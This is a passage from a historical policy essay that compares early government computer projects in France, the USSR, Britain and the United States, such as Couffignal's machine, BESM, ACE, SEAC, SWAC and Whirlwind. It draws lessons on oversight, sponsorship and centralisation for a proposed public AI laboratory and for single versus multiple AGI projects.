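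Britain and France both had national computer projects that failed, but the failure held up the whole country only in France, because officials there had made other users wait. As scientists' need for computers grew, officials told them to wait for Couffignal's machine, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Louis Couffignal*, which draws on the work of the historian Girolamo Ramunni. When the project collapsed, users bought commercial machines, mostly foreign ones, and France had lost years in which it could have been training people. CNRS seems to have chosen the project on Couffignal's reputation and then never checked its progress regularly.

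This counts against the premise about oversight. CNRS did not monitor its only digital computer project. There was no second public project to make the lack of progress obvious, and the private alternative got little attention. François-Henri Raymond's firm, SEA, was already working on a machine of von Neumann's type when Couffignal held a large international conference in Paris in January 1951, which Williams, Kilburn and Wilkes attended. According to Carpenter, who got the account from Mounier-Kuhn, Couffignal asked Raymond to speak only about analogue machines.

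France probably fell behind Britain and the United States for more reasons than the one design decision that *Couffignal Decides against Building a Stored-Program Computer in France* blames. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Cybernetics, Computer Design, and a Meeting of the Minds*, the institute started with only desk calculators confiscated from the Germans. The bankruptcy of Logabax could also have stopped a better design. Still, the case shows how much a single project depends on someone being willing to cancel it.

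### Two rival machines in Moscow

State ownership does not always prevent duplication. The Soviet government set up two competing programmes to build computers in January 1950, according to Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015). The Academy of Sciences was to build BESM under Sergei Lebedev, who was also building MESM in Kiev. The Ministry of Machine Building and Instrument Engineering was to build Strela, whose chief designer was Yuri Bazilevsky.

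A state commission reviewed both designs in April 1951. Malinovsky (2010), in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, reports one member's memory of the argument. Bazilevsky said that Strela, at 2,000 operations a second, could solve every mathematical problem in the Soviet Union within four months, so nobody needed a machine four or five times as fast. Lebedev replied that Strela was too slow to finish a problem between errors. Both projects went ahead.

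Bazilevsky badly underestimated demand. In 1955 the Academy opened a computing centre with one machine of each type. The machines ran day and night and still could not keep up, and the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, drew up the weekly timetable himself. Darwin made a similar mistake about demand when he hoped that one computer could serve all of Britain.

The two teams then clashed over parts. Lebedev had designed BESM to use storage tubes, but the ministry controlled the supply and, according to Malinovsky, gave them only to its own Strela team. Lebedev had to use mercury delay lines instead, which slowed BESM to about Strela's speed. BESM went into operation in April 1953. The government declared Strela the winner and had seven made. Later an Academy commission compared the two machines and unanimously judged that BESM had better prospects. Lebedev got his tubes only after that, around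 the end of 1954. BESM went on to average 8,000 operations a second, and factory production began in 1958.

Malinovsky's book, which is partly a memoir and takes Lebedev's side, is the only source for the ministry's refusal. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *General Purpose Electronic Digital Computer BESM-1* confirms that engineers tried both mercury and storage tubes in BESM, but gives no reason. The ministry may simply have had too few good tubes for two machines. The museum also rates Strela more highly than Malinovsky does, calling it the country's most productive computer for several years. This fits Malinovsky's account if those were mainly the years when BESM lacked its intended memory.

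If Malinovsky is right, the trouble came from letting one competitor control a part that both needed. The equivalent for AI is compute, so where several public laboratories share a state's supercomputers, the body that allocates computing time should not run one of the laboratories. The Soviet rivalry did harm, but it also let the commission compare two working machines, and the government changed course as a result. For the next computer, the M-20, the government made Lebedev chief designer and ordered Bazilevsky's bureau to work with Lebedev's institute. It could hardly have justified that decision in 1950, when neither team had finished a machine.

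### One AGI project or several

The American and international proposals for a single AGI project share some premises, but these are not equally sound. The Defense Production Act gives an American president a power Darwin lacked, to direct supplies towards national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that this might allow one project to take so many chips that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers dispute whether the act goes that far. Even if it does, control over chips would not oblige researchers to join, and some of the best might refuse, as Williams did.

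Cost is a better reason to centralise now than it was in 1950. Copies of the IAS machine became cheaper over time, while the cost of a frontier model has been rising steeply. If EFAI divided its reported computing allowance among three teams, each could repeat Meta's 2024 training run about once a year and do nothing else. If the teams tried to match the largest companies on that allowance, they would probably all fail. If they tested new methods on small models instead, each might have a reasonable chance of success, and the calculation above would then favour splitting the budget.

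The most serious argument for a single project is about safety, and it cannot be answered from the history of early computers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that striving to reach AGI first risks a race to the bottom on safety. Careful testing takes time, so a project that tests less can overtake one that tests more, and each may cut its precautions even if all of them would prefer to go slowly. The paper discusses the United States and China, but the same pressure could act on rival laboratories within one country. Nothing comparable happened between Manchester and Cambridge. If either team had rushed, it would have built an unreliable computer, and the harm would have fallen mainly on its users. Rendall and colleagues fear that people could permanently lose control of systems much more intelligent than themselves.

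A single national project would end the race only within its own country. Only an international monopoly such as MAGIC would also address the race abroad. Rendall and colleagues worry about the narrative that countries are in a race, and they cite the American commission's call for a new Manhattan Project as part of it.

The main objection to a single project is that it has no rival to expose a wrong design. CNRS could keep believing in Couffignal's machine partly because no other French laboratory had shown it a better one. In AI, the mistake could be a safety method that passes its inventors' tests but fails once the system is more capable. With several projects, another team might find the flaw because it tried something else or had no stake in the method.

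Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether to centralise, proposes substitutes for that outside check. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or refuse the training of new models. The staff who estimate the risks would be separate from those who manage them. Each approach to safety would have its own team, because nobody yet knows which will work. Rules like these might well have stopped Couffignal's project early. But one leadership would still decide how much compute each team got, and it could keep a team whose results embarrassed it waiting for compute, as Lebedev was kept waiting for tubes.

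A government could also address the worry about racing without merging its projects. It could set binding rules on how fast they go and how carefully they test, while leaving several laboratories free to choose their own designs. These rules would be hard to enforce, because a regulator sees less of a laboratory than its owner does, and a laboratory that cut its tests short would have a strong reason to hide it. For research on small models, where a mistake does little harm, the history of the postwar computing laboratories favours several projects. For training the most powerful systems, the choice depends on whether a government is more confident that it could police several laboratories or that it would admit when its only laboratory had gone wrong.

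## Assigning design, engineering and authority

Each government-funded project needs someone to design the system, someone to build it and someone who can settle disputes between them. On Turing's ACE project at NPL, the designers and builders had different superiors, and for most of the project nobody could make them work together. NPL's executive committee approved the project in March 1946. A much smaller version ran its first program in May 1950, and the full machine was not working until 1958.

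Copeland and Proudfoot, who quote at length from NPL's minutes and letters, count four attempts to build it.

| Attempt | Builder | Who controlled the engineers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| From early 1946 | Post Office research station | The Post Office | Two engineers made a few delay lines |
| January to autumn 1947 | NPL's Mathematics Division | The division, which had one experienced engineer | NPL's director stopped the work |
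| August 1947 to February 1948 | NPL's Radio Division | The head of its new electronics group | The group was still learning when its head resigned |
| March 1948 to May 1950 | Both divisions together | The two team leaders, by agreement | First program on 10 May 1950 |

### Turing's report and its approval

John Womersley, the applied mathematician who ran NPL's new Mathematics Division, started the project. He had read Turing's 1936 paper on a universal computing machine before the war. Early in 1945 he toured the American computing laboratories, and that June he showed Turing the EDVAC report and persuaded him to join NPL. Turing began work on 1 October and finished a 48-page design by the end of the year.

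The EDVAC report contained little about electronics or programming, whereas Turing's proposal for ACE included circuit diagrams, sample programs and a budget. EDVAC had one central unit for arithmetic, but in ACE particular places in the memory had particular jobs, so sending two numbers to a certain delay line added them together. Turing wanted as little equipment as possible and left complicated operations, such as division, to the programs. The programmer would position each instruction in a delay line so that it emerged just as the machine needed it, which avoided waiting and made ACE fast but hard to program. This also tied the logic of the machine to the exact timing of its memory, so mathematicians and engineers could not easily work on it separately.

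Carpenter and Doran (2014), in *Turing's Zeitgeist*, list sixteen ideas in the report that were missing from the EDVAC design, including a library of reusable subroutines and a way for the machine to load its own first program. They add that the report was not detailed enough to build from. Turning it into hardware required engineers, but the Mathematics Division employed mathematicians.

Estimates of ACE's cost varied widely. Turing's figure was £11,200, while Womersley privately told Darwin to expect £60,000 to £70,000. When the executive committee met in March, Womersley suggested about £10,000 for a pilot version, and the members heard that the full machine might well reach £100,000. They agreed that a close estimate was impossible and resolved unanimously "to support with enthusiasm" building the type of machine Turing proposed. Douglas Hartree, a mathematical physicist on the committee,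 warned that the United States would otherwise dominate the field.

Carpenter and Doran point out that the committee approved the project but not the detailed design. That was sensible in March 1946, when so much was untested. But it left Turing free to keep revising it, and nobody had the job of declaring a version final.

NPL secured money for the machine more easily than engineers. In April, Darwin wrote to NPL's parent body, the Department of Scientific and Industrial Research, that he hoped to have the complete machine in three years. In May, the department's advisory council said it would recommend a total of up to about £100,000 if the first stage went well. According to Beaver (2013), in *Alan Turing's Electronic Nightmare*, the Treasury granted £10,000 for a small machine and guaranteed nothing more. Beaver thinks this uncertainty put needless strain on NPL's managers, but funding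 an untried machine in stages seems reasonable, and £10,000 was enough to begin. Darwin asked for only three people besides Turing because he expected the Post Office to do the engineering.

### The Post Office's two engineers

NPL turned to the Post Office because Flowers, the builder of Colossus, worked at its research station in north London. Gordon Radley, who ran research there, promised ACE the highest priority "possible in the circumstances", a reference to the backlog of telephone work. Flowers reportedly expected to have a minimal machine ready by August or September 1946, but he could spare only two men, William Chandler and Allen Coombs, who had worked with him on Colossus.

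Only the Post Office could decide how to use its engineers. In August, when the minimal machine was supposed to be nearly ready, Darwin conceded that the Post Office could not commit itself very far. In November he complained to Radley about the slow progress, but he could do no more, because Radley did not work for him and had a telephone network to repair.

NPL shared the blame with the Post Office. Coombs, one of the two Post Office engineers, remembered that whenever they asked what to make, NPL had dropped the previous week's idea for a quite different one. Turing was on what he called Version V of the design by May 1946 and Version VII by the end of the year. NPL also considered replacing the delay lines with cathode ray tubes, which would have made most of the engineers' work useless. Eventually the two men refused to continue until they had a settled specification.

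Chandler and Coombs's next project suggests how much the shortage of engineers mattered. They built a large computer, MOSAIC, for the Ministry of Supply from Turing's Version VII. It had about 7,000 valves, and according to Coombs the two of them designed every part of it. It first ran in 1952 or early 1953. Copeland and Proudfoot conclude that with enough engineers a machine close to Turing's design could have run in the very early 1950s, which seems right. But MOSAIC also suggests that the original forecast was hopelessly optimistic. Two excellent engineers with a fixed design took about five years, whereas Flowers had reportedly allowed a few months for a smaller machine whose design kept changing.

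The Post Office arrangement delayed NPL by about a year, in which it got very little hardware. Turing's section, which had grown to three mathematicians, used the time to write programs for the unbuilt machine. By the end of 1946 they had routines for square roots, logarithms, multiplying matrices and solving sets of equations. Turing had argued from the start that programming should begin early, because it would reveal faults in the design and give users something to run on the first day. The year therefore produced some useful work, but much of what the programmers learned led to further design changes, which the engineers then had to absorb.

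### The Test Assembly

Huskey, the former ENIAC engineer, arrived on 4 January 1947 for his year at NPL. He soon proposed that the Mathematics Division stop waiting for outsiders and build a small machine itself. Womersley agreed. Huskey began work with two of Turing's mathematicians, Jim Wilkinson and Mike Woodger, on a simplified Version V that they called the Test Assembly. They planned to start with a single full-length delay line and just enough circuitry to run a simple stored program. They would then expand the machine to about thirteen delay lines and add punched-card input and output and a hardware multiplier, so that it could solve practical problems.

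Turing disliked the plan. In an earlier memo about a proposal from Maurice Wilkes at Cambridge, he had written that it was "rank folly" to develop complicated control circuits merely for a pilot machine. He would accept a small machine with very simple controls that NPL could expand later, and he would run only test problems on it. The Test Assembly had more equipment than a test required but was still far short of ACE. Woodger recalled "a pretty good scene" when Turing found him writing a program for Huskey's version. After that, according to Wilkinson, Turing mostly ignored it.

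Turing had a reasonable objection to the multiplier, which added work without testing anything essential in his design. Huskey's case was stronger overall, because after a year nobody at NPL had shown that any part of ACE would work. Womersley, who had the authority to decide, let Huskey continue. But he does not seem to have persuaded Turing, so the division's only working hardware project went ahead without the support of its chief designer.

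The month Huskey arrived, Turing visited several American computer projects. He reported on 3 February that at every one the engineers worked in the same building as the mathematicians. NPL and the Post Office kept delaying each other over points that a short conversation would have settled, and telephone calls did not help because neither side could see the other's diagrams. The worst misunderstandings were the ones nobody knew to ask about, which would surface only in casual discussion. Turing wanted an engineering section on the ACE site as soon as possible.

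Darwin agreed that NPL should do its own engineering, but he put the work in the Radio Division, under Horace Augustus Thomas, whose background was in radio and industrial electronics. The executive committee heard of the plan in March. At the end of April Womersley and the head of the Radio Division asked Darwin to transfer staff, and in August NPL finally moved them, for six months. Copeland and Proudfoot think the whole process could have taken six weeks. On 18 August Darwin opened the new team's first meeting by saying that the Mathematics Division had, as it were, issued a contract to the Radio Division. The engineers were now on site, but Darwin still treated them as contractors, much as they had been at the Post Office.

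The two groups soon fell out. Six days before the meeting, NPL's secretary had warned Darwin that Thomas was acting as though he were founding his own division. In September, while Turing and Huskey were on leave, someone moved most of the equipment from their laboratory to the Radio Division, and the Mathematics Division had to write and ask for a list of what had been moved. Thomas then persuaded Darwin that his own group should do all the construction. That autumn Darwin ordered the Mathematics Division to stop work on the Test Assembly, and Huskey recalled that morale collapsed.

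Copeland and Proudfoot call this one of the worst administrative decisions of the project. They argue that a rudimentary Test Assembly could easily have run a trial program before the middle of 1948, ahead of Manchester. In October 1947, Womersley and a colleague expected the machine to be ready by the end of November. Huskey, who knew it best, said later that he had never hoped to see it working before he left in December but had expected the group to finish it in 1948.

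NPL could plausibly have run a trial with one delay line in 1948, but not completed a useful computer that year. When it revived the machine in the spring of 1948, a larger and better-trained team redesigned all the electronics, struggled with the delay-line amplifiers at the end of 1949 and took 26 months to get a program running. Darwin's order therefore probably deprived NPL of the credit for the world's first stored-program computer and delayed a practical one by perhaps six months or a year.

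Darwin took the job from the group that had begun it and gave it to people who first had to learn how to do it. There was a case for this, since two groups in one laboratory were starting on the same machine and the only experienced computer engineer was about to go home to America. But Womersley had suggested a better solution in August, which was for Thomas's engineers to join Huskey's group and work on the Test Assembly together.

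### From a stopped project to a working computer

Thomas's engineers spent the next few months learning to handle electronic pulses. Two of them, Edward Newman and David Clayden, already knew how, having come from the electronics company EMI's research laboratories. Turing left in the autumn for a sabbatical in Cambridge. Darwin told the department that ACE had reached the stage of "ironmongery" and that other people were taking over the main work. In February 1948 Thomas resigned to join Unilever, the soap manufacturer. Womersley reckoned soon afterwards that the hardware had probably been as far advanced 18 months earlier, in the autumn of 1946. Turing resigned in May and went to Manchester.

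Thomas's successor, Francis Morley Colebrook, took over in March. He was uneasy about what he had inherited, so he suggested to Wilkinson, who now led the mathematicians, that the two groups work together. Wilkinson was astonished. The combined team went back to the Test Assembly and renamed it the pilot model. Wilkinson later admitted that the two machines were more alike than "it was diplomatic to say much about". The team replaced Huskey's circuits with the kind that Newman and Clayden had used at EMI. The mathematicians learned to solder and sat in a row, passing components down the line.

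English Electric, whose chairman was on NPL's executive committee, lent engineers and wiremen to help finish the machine. They joined a team whose work was already well advanced, and the Treasury approved their contract only in May 1949, so Beaver overstates their part when he credits them with finally building the machine from January 1949.

On 10 May 1950 the Pilot ACE ran its first program, which turned on a row of 32 lights at a speed set by the input switches. The machine first ran for half an hour without an error in September. By mid-1951 it was doing more than half of the Mathematics Division's computing, though in October Colebrook still did not count this as regular service. Steady operation began after NPL moved the machine to the division in February 1952. In the first eight weeks it was switched on for 370 hours, with 92 spent on maintenance, 175 on training and program testing,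 and 103 on work for paying customers.

Those customers made the Pilot ACE a success. In 1954 it earned £24,000 from more than 80 jobs, and over its life it brought in about £100,000, roughly what the department had been prepared to spend on the full ACE. Darwin had written in April 1946 that a small machine would be too limited to be worth building for its own sake.

The earnings also allow a rough estimate of what the delay cost. Colebrook's team took 26 of the 50 months between approval and the first program, so the earlier arrangements used up two years. At the 1954 rate, two more years of service would have brought in £48,000. The true loss was probably smaller, because fewer customers would have known what to use a computer for in 1950. The delay did more harm to the full ACE, which NPL did not begin until the autumn of 1954. When the machine began running in late 1958, it still used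 valves and mercury delay lines, although transistors and magnetic memory were available. English Electric had by then been selling the DEUCE, its commercial version of the pilot, for three years.

### Four faults, and how much each one mattered

NPL's worst mistake was keeping designers and builders in separate organisations. It did so twice, with the Post Office and with the Radio Division, and made little progress either time. When the two groups worked together, they finished in rather less time than Cambridge had needed for EDSAC. The comparison slightly overstates their speed, because they could draw on the earlier work, including programs the mathematicians had already written.

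The Post Office also had more urgent work than ACE, and closer contact would not have changed that. Even if Chandler and Coombs had moved to Teddington and spoken to Turing every day, the Post Office would still have had only two people on the project. NPL could see from Radley's first letter that the Post Office put telephones ahead of ACE, yet Darwin did not begin looking seriously for another builder until August 1946.

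The quarrel over a small first machine dated from the project's approval. The committee had discussed a £10,000 pilot, and the department had made further funding depend on it. Turing doubted that a pilot was worth building unless it was part of the full machine. Neither Darwin nor Womersley seems to have agreed the pilot's purpose with him beforehand, and when Huskey built one, the project's sponsor and its designer wanted different machines.

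Darwin could stop work at NPL with a single instruction, but to find engineers he had to ask the Post Office, the radar establishment or a university, and all of them could refuse. Even moving his own staff between divisions took from April to August. A director in that position is likely to reorganise or halt work because he has the power to do so, and this can look like progress when nothing else is available.

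Correcting any one of these faults would probably not have been enough. Even if the Post Office had had ten engineers free, they would still have received a new design every few weeks. Freezing Version V in May 1946 would have saved Chandler and Coombs much wasted effort, but judging by MOSAIC, they would probably still have needed years to build it. Moving the engineers onto the site was a good idea, but it failed because Darwin kept them apart from the designers.

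### Who was responsible

Historians disagree about who was to blame. Copeland and Proudfoot blame NPL's administrators, above all Darwin and Thomas, and believe that good management would have given Britain a working computer in 1948. Letters and minutes support this view. Their account is less convincing where it treats Turing as little more than a victim, because they themselves provide much of the evidence that he kept changing the design and stood aside from the Test Assembly.

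Womersley has had a poor reputation. Beaver, following Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, describes him as a "yes-man". *John Womersley* (Carpenter and Doran, 2014) argues that ACE would not have got under way without him, and attributes the delays to Post Office politics and to Darwin. The record largely supports this view. Womersley recruited Turing, gave Darwin a far more realistic cost estimate than Turing's, backed Huskey's machine and proposed merging the groups seven months before Colebrook did so. He also ran a whole division, which he built up from nothing to a staff of 60.

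The same historians concede that Womersley seems to have lost interest in ACE. They describe him as a manager who appointed capable section leaders and let them work without interference. This approach had worked well with his wartime statisticians, but it worked badly with Turing, a section leader who thought the division was building the wrong machine. Someone needed either to persuade him or to overrule him openly.

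Beaver gives more weight to Turing's character. Turing preferred to work alone, had been a disorganised administrator during the war and was openly rude to Womersley in the office. He also wanted to model the brain, while his employers wanted calculations done. Some of this certainly slowed the project. Yet Turing correctly identified NPL's main fault in February 1947, a year before anyone fixed it, and proposed that people work more closely together. Beaver notes that Wilkinson brought news of cuts and crises to Turing in Cambridge, and concludes that Turing was not the only cause of the trouble.

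The order of events helps to separate these explanations. Turing was away from the autumn of 1947, and the project still did not move for the next few months, so removing him was not enough. Progress began when Colebrook replaced Thomas and combined the two groups. In March 1948 Darwin was still director and Womersley still ran the division, so replacing them was not necessary. Because Colebrook's arrival and the merger came at once, nobody can tell how much of the progress was due to the new arrangement and how much to his tact, which Wilkinson praised warmly. Thomas might have run a joint team just as badly. Still, the evidence points more to the relations between the two groups than to any one man's failings, and a founder can do something about those relations in advance.

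### A laboratory that uses other people's supercomputers

EFAI's resources will be divided in a similar way at first. It is to use the public computing capacity that Élysée describes, so its researchers will depend on machines that other bodies own and run. Their great advantage over Turing is that the machines already work. NPL needed engineers to develop a new kind of memory, while EFAI needs them to fit its software to a particular supercomputer, find the chips that fail during a long training run and restart the job. That should take weeks or months, not years. But many of the people who know these machines best work for the centres that operate them, and those centres also serve other users.

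A supercomputer centre could in good faith make EFAI the same promise that Radley made NPL. The founders should ask what happens when a national research programme and EFAI want the same machine in the same month, and who decides. The 100 million GPU-hours a year that Le Fil IA reports would not settle this, even if the figure is right. It could mean 11,400 chips running all year, twice as many for six months, or spare hours scattered among other people's jobs. Scattered hours are nearly useless for training a large model, which needs thousands of chips at once for weeks. An agreement would have to specify how many chips EFAI gets together, on what dates, and whether it can carry unused hours forward. Without that right, a six-month delay in finding engineers would waste 50 million GPU-hours, more than Meta reported using to train its largest Llama 3.1 model.

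EFAI also needs one person with the authority to freeze a version of the design for a particular training run while the researchers carry on with the next version. The researchers are meant to look for untried kinds of AI, so they will and should change their minds often, but the engineers preparing a large run need a version that stays the same until the run is over. Turing's Versions V and VII became working machines, the Pilot ACE and MOSAIC, only after the revisions had stopped. EFAI should also decide before training its first small model whether that model is only a test or is meant for outside users, because the two require different amounts of work.

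If the machines meant for EFAI are late, its director could rent others, an option Darwin lacked. When the Post Office failed him, NPL looked for a company to build ACE, but the large firms were too busy with televisions and other consumer goods, and it could not find a suitable small one. Today a laboratory can rent AI chips commercially. Private partners have promised €800 million, according to Libnanews, which is €160 million a year over five years. At €2 an hour, 10 million GPU-hours would cost €20 million, an eighth of one year's share. EFAI could afford this in an emergency, provided the founders let the director spend the money without first asking the bodies whose machines are late.

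Turing's advice about sharing a building needs some adjustment. Engineers can now operate a supercomputer from another country and share diagrams while they talk, so the laboratory does not have to sit beside its machines. But engineers and researchers still need casual discussion. If the engineers remain at the computing centres and the researchers work elsewhere, each group may again assume that the other has understood. Secondment would help, but NPL needed almost four months to move a few people between two of its own divisions, and EFAI would have to move them between employers in different countries. Telecompaper reports that EFAI is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027. If secondments take six months to arrange, then to have engineers in place by June, the founders would have had to begin arranging them on the day they launched the laboratory.

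## Finding a sponsor and choosing the first machine

When NPL's committee approved ACE in 1946, its members wanted Britain to have the machine, but none seems to have had work that needed it by a particular date. NPL found paying customers for the Pilot ACE after it was running. The US National Bureau of Standards (NBS) started two computers in 1948 for sponsors who were already waiting for machines from industry and losing patience, and both were running within two years.

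### Two machines that NBS had not planned to build

NBS was buying UNIVACs for other agencies and had no firm plan to build a computer itself. It had asked three computing pioneers, George Stibitz, John von Neumann and Howard Aiken, what its role should be, and they advised it to improve components rather than build whole machines. Harry Huskey joined NBS in January 1948 after a year at NPL. According to his history, which Hestenes and Todd (1991) reprint in *NBS-INA*, the UNIVACs were falling behind schedule, and he and a colleague persuaded John Curtiss, who ran the bureau's mathematics laboratories, to gamble on building a machine that would be ready sooner. Mina Rees of the Office of Naval Research backed them, and in May 1948 the council of agencies that advised Curtiss agreed to a machine in Washington.

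Part of the pressure came from George Dantzig, an Air Force mathematician who had developed linear programming, a way of finding the best plan when many activities compete for limited resources. Its calculations were far too long to do by hand. Dantzig was to be the main user of one of the UNIVACs, and when the delay became clear, according to NIST, he urged the Air Force to contract with NBS for an interim machine. The Census Bureau wanted to test automatic methods on the 1950 census, which would begin that April whether or not a computer was ready. The Army and NBS's own scientists were also waiting for a computer.

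The machine was SEAC. *The National Bureau of Standards eastern automatic computer* (1951) describes the original proposal as a "stop-gap" until full-scale commercial equipment arrived. Its delay-line memory held only 3,072 bytes. It went into continuous operation in May 1950, a year before the first UNIVAC delivery, and lasted 14 years. In its early years it ran day and night, seven days a week. NIST reports that it worked reliably 77 per cent of the time over its first three years, even though engineers kept taking it over to test new components. Its users did nuclear energy calculations and computed mathematical tables. In 1957 NBS staff used it to scan the first picture into a computer, and they later programmed it to search files of chemical structures for the Patent Office.

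Calling SEAC an interim machine probably helped in two ways. Its designers had little reason to keep adding features, since a bigger machine was coming from elsewhere. The label also let NBS get round a rule that, as Hestenes and Todd explain, stopped it from competing with industry by building its own computers but allowed it to construct experimental models.

The second machine, SWAC, replaced a purchase that had fallen through. NBS had wanted a UNIVAC for its new Institute for Numerical Analysis at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where mathematicians were to develop methods for using computers. But NBS could not spend military money at Eckert and Mauchly's firm because of a security problem there. Raytheon, the only other supplier to make an offer, asked too high a price. In October 1948 the council decided that Huskey should build a computer in Los Angeles.

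The Air Force paid for SWAC. NBS received $330,000 to cover both SWAC and a machine that Raytheon was to build for the Air Force. The council did not want a copy of what others were building, and it insisted on a design that would let Huskey switch to a magnetic drum if the new memory failed. He chose the storage tubes he had seen at Manchester and borrowed most of the rest. Computer History Museum's *SWAC* quotes his plan to build with "the minimum of circuit development", taking the arithmetic circuits from MIT's Whirlwind and the memory from Williams's published work. He started in an empty room in January 1949 with three main engineers, one each for memory, arithmetic and control. They finished assembling the machine in July 1950, 21 months after the council's decision. At about 16,000 additions a second, it was the fastest computer then in existence.

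SWAC did less well on service at first. Its memory held 256 words, though Huskey had hoped for 512 or even 1,024. The tubes came from a converted mattress factory, and specks of burnt lint on their screens ruined spots meant to hold digits. The first magnetic drum, intended as extra storage, slowly went out of round. The engineers took until about mid-1953 to get a replacement drum working and redesign the tube circuits for reliability, nearly twice as long as it had taken to build the machine. An Air Force office that needed answers in 1950 would have been better off with SEAC, which was slower but used a memory that people understood.

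SWAC was eventually worth the wait. Computer History Museum's *What Happened on August 17th* lists searching for prime numbers, solving equations and X-ray crystallography among the machine's uses. Chemists used it to work out the structure of a derivative of vitamin B12, and physicists wrote a program for it that became a standard tool for analysing how particles scatter. It ran until 1967.

### Huskey at NPL and at NBS

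Huskey proposed a small, simplified computer at two government laboratories within two years. Both times his immediate superior liked the idea. At NPL the director took the Test Assembly away from him before it ran, but at NBS Huskey finished the machine.

Sponsorship is a plausible reason for the difference. At NPL, no outside agency was waiting for Huskey's machine, so Darwin could stop it without answering to a customer. Curtiss had taken the Air Force's money, and representatives of the Air Force and the Office of Naval Research sat on the council that had approved SWAC. A director who wanted to hand the work to another division would have had to persuade them first.

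But much else had changed by 1949, including Huskey's knowledge of electronics. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Harry Huskey* (2006), he says he learned electronics in England, largely from an MIT book on digital circuits. Williams had also shown by then that his computer memory worked. In Britain, Huskey and Jim Wilkinson had hunted for parts in military surplus dumps, whereas in Los Angeles many aircraft industry firms would bid to make them, and Huskey could hire engineers. He would probably have done better the second time at any laboratory, including NPL. He is also the main source for both sides of the comparison, and he gave the interview nearly sixty years later.

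The interview also suggests that an urgent user does not always guide a project towards the right design. When asked whether the mathematicians at the institute had told him what speed or storage their problems required, Huskey replied, "Nobody said that." He kept the number of instructions small so that he could build the machine in a reasonable time. The Air Force gave SWAC money and protection but left the specification to the engineer. That may have been an advantage, because nobody at the sponsor's end kept changing it.

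### Whirlwind and the Air Force

Whirlwind was ambitious and slow to build. The Navy started it at MIT in 1944 as a flight simulator that could imitate different aircraft. Its young leader, Jay Forrester, first planned an analogue machine, then decided that only a digital computer could do the job, and that it would have to respond as fast as a pilot moved the controls. By 1948 his team had put the simulator aside and was working only on the computer. The Navy had paid for a simulator and was now getting a general-purpose computer, much faster and more reliable than most scientists thought they needed.

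At its height Whirlwind cost about $1 million a year. Every four months, Forrester's team spent as much as the whole $330,000 for SWAC and the Raytheon machine. The Office of Naval Research had taken over the funding, and its mathematicians could see that von Neumann's group in Princeton was spending far less. Rees, who had supported SEAC, was among those who doubted the project. In early 1950 the office proposed to cut Whirlwind's funding to around $250,000 for the following year, too little to keep the team together.

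By then the Air Force had a use for the machine. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and the United States had no good way to combine reports from many radars fast enough to direct fighters towards incoming bombers. George Valley, an MIT physicist who chaired an Air Force committee on air defence, was looking for a computer and learned in January 1950 that MIT had one. The Air Force took on most of the cost. In April 1951 operators used Whirlwind and radar data to guide one aircraft to intercept another. The work led to SAGE, the continental air defence system, and to the Lincoln Laboratory. Engineers who left the laboratory later took what they had learned into industry.

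Air defence required the speed and reliability that had looked extravagant to a mathematics office. The Navy's judgement was therefore reasonable for its own purposes, even though it was wrong for the country's. Forrester could not have planned on air defence needing his machine. If the Soviet test had come two years later, or if Valley had worked at another university, historians would probably describe Whirlwind as an expensive failure. An urgent user can rescue an oversized project, but SEAC and SWAC were small enough not to need rescuing.

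### Forecasting the weather every day

Weather services had more regular deadlines, since a forecast is useless once the day has passed. After the 1950 demonstration on ENIAC, meteorologists in several countries knew what a computer might do. Yang gives the dates when they began using computers.

| Country | Who wanted the forecasts | First computer of its own | First operational forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
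| United States | Civilian, Air Force and Navy weather services | 1955 | 1955 |
| Sweden | Air Force | None; rented time on BESK | 1954, in a military exercise |
| Japan | Meteorological Agency and university researchers | 1959 | 1959 |
| Britain | Meteorological Office | 1959 | 1965 |

Three American weather services set up the Joint Numerical Weather Prediction Unit on 1 July 1953 and staffed it equally. The unit decided early to issue a computed forecast every day instead of developing tools that forecasters might adopt later. It tested its models on an IBM 701 at IBM's headquarters in late 1954 and installed its own 701 the next year. The first forecasts were disappointing. Accuracy did not improve noticeably until 1958, and the computer began to beat human forecasters only around 1960. Yang argues that the daily routine made the unit deal early with dull but essential problems, such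 as feeding in weather data automatically. The unit also needed sponsors who would tolerate years of poor results, and the three services did.

The Meteorological Office had no computer of its own until 1959. Its researchers first borrowed one from the catering company Lyons, then used Manchester University's at weekends, and Yang says they made little progress between 1956 and 1959. Borrowing probably does not fully explain the delay. The Swedes did not own their machine either, and the British took another six years to produce forecasts after getting their own computer, while the Japanese were producing them in the year theirs arrived.

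Part of this was bad luck, because the simplest model happened to suit the weather of the American east coast better than that of the Atlantic. Reginald Sutcliffe, who ran the British research, preferred a more realistic model that needed more computing power than he had. He also had mixed feelings about the goal, and wrote in 1956 that if machines succeeded, "one satisfying profession will be lost to man". In 1965 a new director, John Mason, gave the office the deadline it had lacked by announcing that computed forecasts would begin in about a month. His staff asked for another six to twelve months, but they met the date, and the forecast they showed the press on 2 November was their best for several months.

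Sweden offers a cleaner comparison than Britain and the United States, because the computer and the scientists were the same for both potential sponsors. Carl-Gustaf Rossby, the meteorologist who led the Swedish work, first took his method to the national weather institute, whose leaders thought anything so experimental belonged in a university. He then went to the Air Force's weather service, whose head, Oskar Herlin, believed ordinary short-range forecasting had stopped improving. In September 1954, 45,000 troops were to rehearse for nuclear war in central Sweden, and their commanders needed to know which way high-altitude winds would carry imaginary fallout. The computed forecasts did much better than the traditional ones. The civilian institute began producing its own computed forecasts in 1961.

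Both Swedish services needed good forecasts, but only the Air Force needed them on a particular date and had a leader who thought the existing method was inadequate. Those two things seem to matter more in a potential sponsor than the general size or importance of the need.

### When sponsors withdrew

The Institute for Numerical Analysis, which housed SWAC, depended on outside funding. In the 1953 budget year, Curtiss's division spent $1,546,200, of which $128,400, or about eight per cent, came from NBS's own appropriation. Most of the rest came from the armed services. The Office of Naval Research paid for nearly all the institute's mathematics, and the Air Force had paid to build SWAC and provided the computing service's working capital.

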